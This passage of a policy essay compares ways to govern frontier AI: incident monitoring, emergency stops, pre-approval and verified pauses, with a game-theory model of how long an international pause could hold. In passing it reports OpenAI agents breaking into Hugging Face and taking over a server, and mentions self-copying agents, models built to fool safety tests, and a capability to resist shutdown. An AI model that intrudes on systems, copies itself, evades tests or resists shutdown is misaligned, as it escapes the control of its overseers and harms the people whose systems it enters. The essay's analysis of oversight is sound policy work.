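The usual reply is that many harms build up gradually, so people can correct mistakes as they go. Fraud, biased hiring and lost jobs, for example, leave evidence before they reach full scale. An official who waits for that evidence can choose a narrower remedy and is less likely to ban something useful. Naam's figures support this argument, because AI that is much weaker at real work than the charts suggest should change the world more slowly.

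For harms like these, the slow chain is often good enough, because a late correction still protects many people, as it does with medicines. The gaps Perez found in such cases were mostly legal or institutional, so a regulator with ordinary powers and a few months to investigate could do a great deal.

The reply is weakest for stolen weights, the open release of a dangerous model, and agents that copy themselves. The first incident may leave no time to respond, and correcting the mistake afterwards helps only with the next model. Pre-approval, strong security and automatic cutoffs suit those risks better than incident reports do. Attacks like the one on Hugging Face are an intermediate case. They develop within days, so only a fast process from detection to halt can stop them, but the victim can usually rebuild its systems.

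Gradual harms can become hard to reverse too. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI among the developments that would be hard to undo, and Britain had a similar problem with Huawei, whose equipment became too important to remove quickly. Years of chip sales could produce the same result without any single sale looking alarming. The IAEA looks separately for a large diversion and for a series of small ones that add up to a bomb's worth of material, partly by checking the accounts over a whole period. On fixed dates, an AI regulator could likewise count chips and review how much hospitals and banks rely on particular models, whether or not anyone had reported an incident.

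## What a pause would need, and whether it does better

Stolen weights and self-copying agents may leave officials no time to act on a warning. A pause could avoid that problem by stopping the work before any warning comes, but its supporters disagree about what should stop and for how long. Some want all advanced development to stop now, and others only after a particular warning sign. A milder proposal would make companies wait before using each new model to build the next, and the mildest would only slow them down.

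### Stopping now

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want an immediate general pause. In September 2026 they announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who try to get around the rules and a "corporate death penalty" on companies. Congress has not passed the bill.

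The pause would end once a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. That condition depends on the regulator's readiness, so the models might be no safer when it is met. Meeting it could also take years, as it did when the government paused funding for some virus research in 2014.

Representative Ro Khanna has planned a narrower bill that would ban only self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Barnett and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international halt, although Barnett would exempt existing models.

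In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would not make the driver safe, because nobody can see the edge. But the comparison includes only one driver, and most objections to a pause are about what other AI developers would do.

### Stopping on a signal

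On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one. According to Notebookcheck, the trigger they had in mind was AI taking over AI research.

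Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic set a different condition in June, favouring a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why, reporting that no single lab can realistically slow down alone. The condition is reasonable, but if every company adopts it, each can wait indefinitely for the others.

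OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But the trigger for OpenAI's pause was an intrusion that had already happened. An earlier trigger, such as Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, would have been more useful but easier to dispute.

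### Waiting between models

Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei instead proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but has adopted only 14 days at Anthropic. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait.

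The wait slows research by making capability researchers use an older model. If time horizons double every 110 days, as METR's recent figures suggest, a model that is 14 days older has a time horizon about 8% shorter, and one that is 60 to 90 days older has a time horizon 31% to 43% shorter. A wait of 60 to 90 days could therefore slow research noticeably, while a 14-day wait mainly gives people time to look at the new model before it starts work.

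Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half, close to the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

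The fast chain described earlier also takes 14 days, so an embedded evaluator and an official with stop power could just about act within Anthropic's wait. The slow chain takes 128 days, longer than even a 90-day wait.

A company could evade the rule by improving its models in small steps, so that no new model counts as much more capable. It could also describe capability research as safety research, since a model that finds bugs in a monitoring system can also find them in training software. Someone would have to read the logs of how employees used the new model.

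### Going more slowly

In September Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so they could use the extra time well.

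Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's, according to a quote in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. AI progress could therefore speed up and still count as paced. Such a slowdown would prevent a sudden explosion in capability, but it would disappoint anyone who thinks the present pace is already too fast.

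The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on 7 December, would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs could use for self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and outsiders would verify monthly safety reports. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but inspectors would still have to determine how much of it each lab used for self-improvement.

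### The objection from David Sacks

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, opposes government control of the pace of AI development. He said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that safety is up to developers and that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval system, to discipline companies. On this view, the labs can slow down whenever they like and need nothing from the government in return.

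Sacks is right that no law prevents a company from slowing down, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have halted work without being ordered to. But they halted for only weeks, and neither could count on its competitors to do the same. The EU's strict product liability rules, which apply from 9 December, may give some evidence of how well liability works, though only for harms that leave someone able to sue.

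Sacks also objects to a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations. That is about a hundredth of what leading models use, so the rule could burden small developers and help their richest competitors (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). This is a good argument against imposing expensive duties at that level, but a much weaker one against only requiring developers to register their training runs.

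### Who would check that the work had stopped

A pause needs much of the same monitoring as the rules it would replace. Someone has to detect a forbidden training run, decide whether it is a breach, order a response, and say when work may resume. Sanders and Casar's new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown.

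The agency would also have to decide what the ban covered. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that a developer could easily modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Lawyers could dispute the meaning of "easily" and "broad" for years, and if read loosely, the definition might cover models already on sale.

Anthropic said in June that a lasting pause would need participation from the leading labs and a credible way to show they had slowed down. Scientific American reports that the company pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that the company's statement was not "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic's six-week delay five months later is some evidence against his view, though outsiders can't verify it.

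The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a discouraging precedent for a pause. Inspectors could count missiles and watch factory gates, and the two countries destroyed about 2,700 missiles. The United States still withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. A training run is easier to hide than a missile programme once it no longer needs a huge data centre.

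### Whether a ban is easier to check than a safety standard

The essay *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* argues that an international safety standard would be even harder to enforce than a full stop, so the usual objection that a stop is too hard to enforce applies more strongly to the standard.

To enforce a standard, the United States and China would first have to agree on tests. But no set of tests can yet show that a model won't escape human control, and developers can design models to fool the tests that exist. Each government would also prefer tests that favoured its own models. A ban on large training runs avoids most of these disputes, because inspectors can look for large clusters of chips without judging whether the resulting model is safe.

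The essay doubts that even a training ban would be enough. Companies could make existing models more powerful by giving them better tools, or split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. A country that kept its chips could also abandon the agreement and become a threat within days by modifying a model it already had. The essay therefore favours dismantling the supply chain for AI chips. A country that wanted to cheat would then have to rebuild its factories, which would probably give the others years to negotiate.

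This makes checking easier by making the agreement much more drastic, and the essay deliberately sets aside the political difficulty. One reader replied that the United States and China were far more likely to agree on safe AI than to agree to stop making advanced semiconductors. The reader also thought a pause would leave AI development to secret projects and rogue groups, whereas testing would keep it in companies that outsiders could watch. On this view, weak tests are a reason to demand more evidence. Independent reviewers would judge a developer's whole case for safety, and the standard could become strict enough to stop development if the evidence was bad.

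The reader's political argument is the stronger one, but independent review would be hard to carry out between rivals. Even at a cooperative company, METR could give only a wide range for how much research had sped up. Chinese and American reviewers' estimates would probably differ by more than the width of that range.

A computing limit would also become more complicated over time, because developers keep learning to do more with less computing power. At the rates Barnett cites, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year to keep out the same capability. Officials would have to decide which figure was right, and each reduction would extend the limit to more of the small developers Sacks worries about.

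### Why an agreement could run out of time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses game theory to ask how long a pause between two rival countries could last. Gan tests the analysis on Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters.

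In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind another. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. It would slow down as it got closer, because 81% of its early progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas and it would have fewer left to absorb.

Suppose both countries agree to pause, but the follower secretly continues. Gan's response window runs from the start of the secret work until it succeeds, so any delay in detecting the cheating leaves less time to respond. If inspectors catch the follower in time, the leader restarts and both countries race.

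Gan gives each country these payoffs, in arbitrary units:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

If p is the chance of catching a cheat in time, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when:

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

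This requires p to be at least 32%. The chance depends on how intensively inspectors monitor and how long they have:

p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Here w is the window in months and m is the average number of times per month that inspectors would detect continuing secret work. To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. With a 12-month window, m must be at least about 0.032, or one detection every 31 months.

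Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the pause. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m, where m is the number of findings per month, so neither will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. The agreement can therefore hold only while the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

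The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example. A secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up faster, even though neither country has visibly advanced.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
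| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

At the original monitoring cost, cooperation lasts until month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, close to the end of the pause, when a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. At the original cost, a leader that needs two months to restart its own programme can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

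Countries could also extend the agreement to month 25.5 by committing to the same safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable. Limiting new chips would address the cause directly, because in Gan's model the window stops shrinking if the follower's research capacity stops growing. This supports the essay's focus on chip supply, although better algorithms could still shorten the window in practice.

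Deterrence offers limited protection at the minimum level of monitoring, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

Gan assumed the inputs, so the dates are not forecasts. The capability gap and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the estimates of how much countries value survival and control. Small changes in the inputs can shift the dates a lot. If the leader expected to win 60% of the control in a race instead of half, cooperation would end at month 2.9. The clearest lesson is that the monitoring a pause needs should increase over time, even if both sides comply.

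### When one country slows down alone

Gan also finds that one country's safety rules can increase the danger to everyone. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It rises to 97% if the leader limits its monthly risk, even though the danger from the leader's own AI falls, and to 87% if the leader has to do its research with older models. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, and give the follower time to catch up.

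The result deserves attention because making researchers use older models is close to Amodei's waiting period. But it doesn't show that restraint by one country always backfires. In the same example, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, reduces the global risk to 29%. The increase also depends on assuming that the first country to finish developing advanced AI ends the danger from both countries. Without that assumption, the risk is 99% in a race, 99% under the monthly limit and 97% with older models, so neither rule increases the risk.

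These percentages also start from an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe from the leader's AI alone, which many researchers would find far too high. The useful finding is that a country that slows down alone may do better to start early than to wait until its models are most dangerous.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei would pair domestic limits with export controls, tighter security and a ban on Chinese access to remote data centres. Gan's model gives this combination some support, since halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas extends its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. But those measures could also make China less willing to sign an agreement, an effect the model leaves out.

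### Four designs on the same tests

| Design | Speed | False stops | Evasion | Political durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | No deadline for a halt; the company decides | Few | Report narrowly, or look less closely | High: three states have passed such laws |
| Monitoring with an emergency stop | About two weeks in the fast chain | Some, but short if orders expire quickly | Hide internal models, or contest the order | Medium: officials must be willing to use it |
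| Pre-approval | Work can't start without permission | Every harmless model waits | Stay below the threshold, or keep the model in-house | Hard to pass, but drug approval has lasted for decades |
| Verified pause | Stops declared work in advance; may miss secret work | Harmless development stops too | Train in secret, abroad or with fewer chips | Low: rival governments must keep agreeing |

Pre-approval and a pause look fastest because nobody has to notice a danger first, but they work only on the activities they cover. Neither pre-approval for public releases nor a ban on new training would necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had already trained the models and was testing them internally. An emergency stop that covered internal use could have ended the tests if someone had told the official about the server takeover on 5 July.

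A pause does worst on false stops. If five companies like the one in the earlier example stopped for a year, they would lose $50 billion in profit. The pause would need a 33% chance of preventing $100 billion in harm to be worthwhile, compared with about 1.1% for one company's six-week halt. Supporters of a pause would reply that the harm could be human extinction, so even a small chance of it is worth avoiding. Their case therefore depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, and researchers disagree widely about that.

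Every design can be evaded, but the consequences differ. A company that hides an incident from regulators under a monitoring law conceals one danger, while a country that trains in secret during a pause could overtake everyone who complied. A verified pause therefore needs the most intrusive inspections. An emergency stop can do some good with an evaluator in each company and a way to reach the right official.

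Monitoring has lasted politically because it requires little of companies. Congress may consider stronger measures when Democrats take control in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. An international pause would also have to survive changes of government. Plan A's five years would include at least one American presidential election, and the agreement would need more monitoring each year as voters got used to nothing going wrong.

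Amodei's outline combines several of these designs. It would require testing and embedded evaluators, and it would let the government block releases and internal training through a defined administrative process. Congress could pass those parts without an agreement with China, and the inspectors would gain experience that a verified pause would need. Counting chips and learning to audit training runs could take years, so a government that didn't start until it wanted a pause would probably have no reliable way to verify one.
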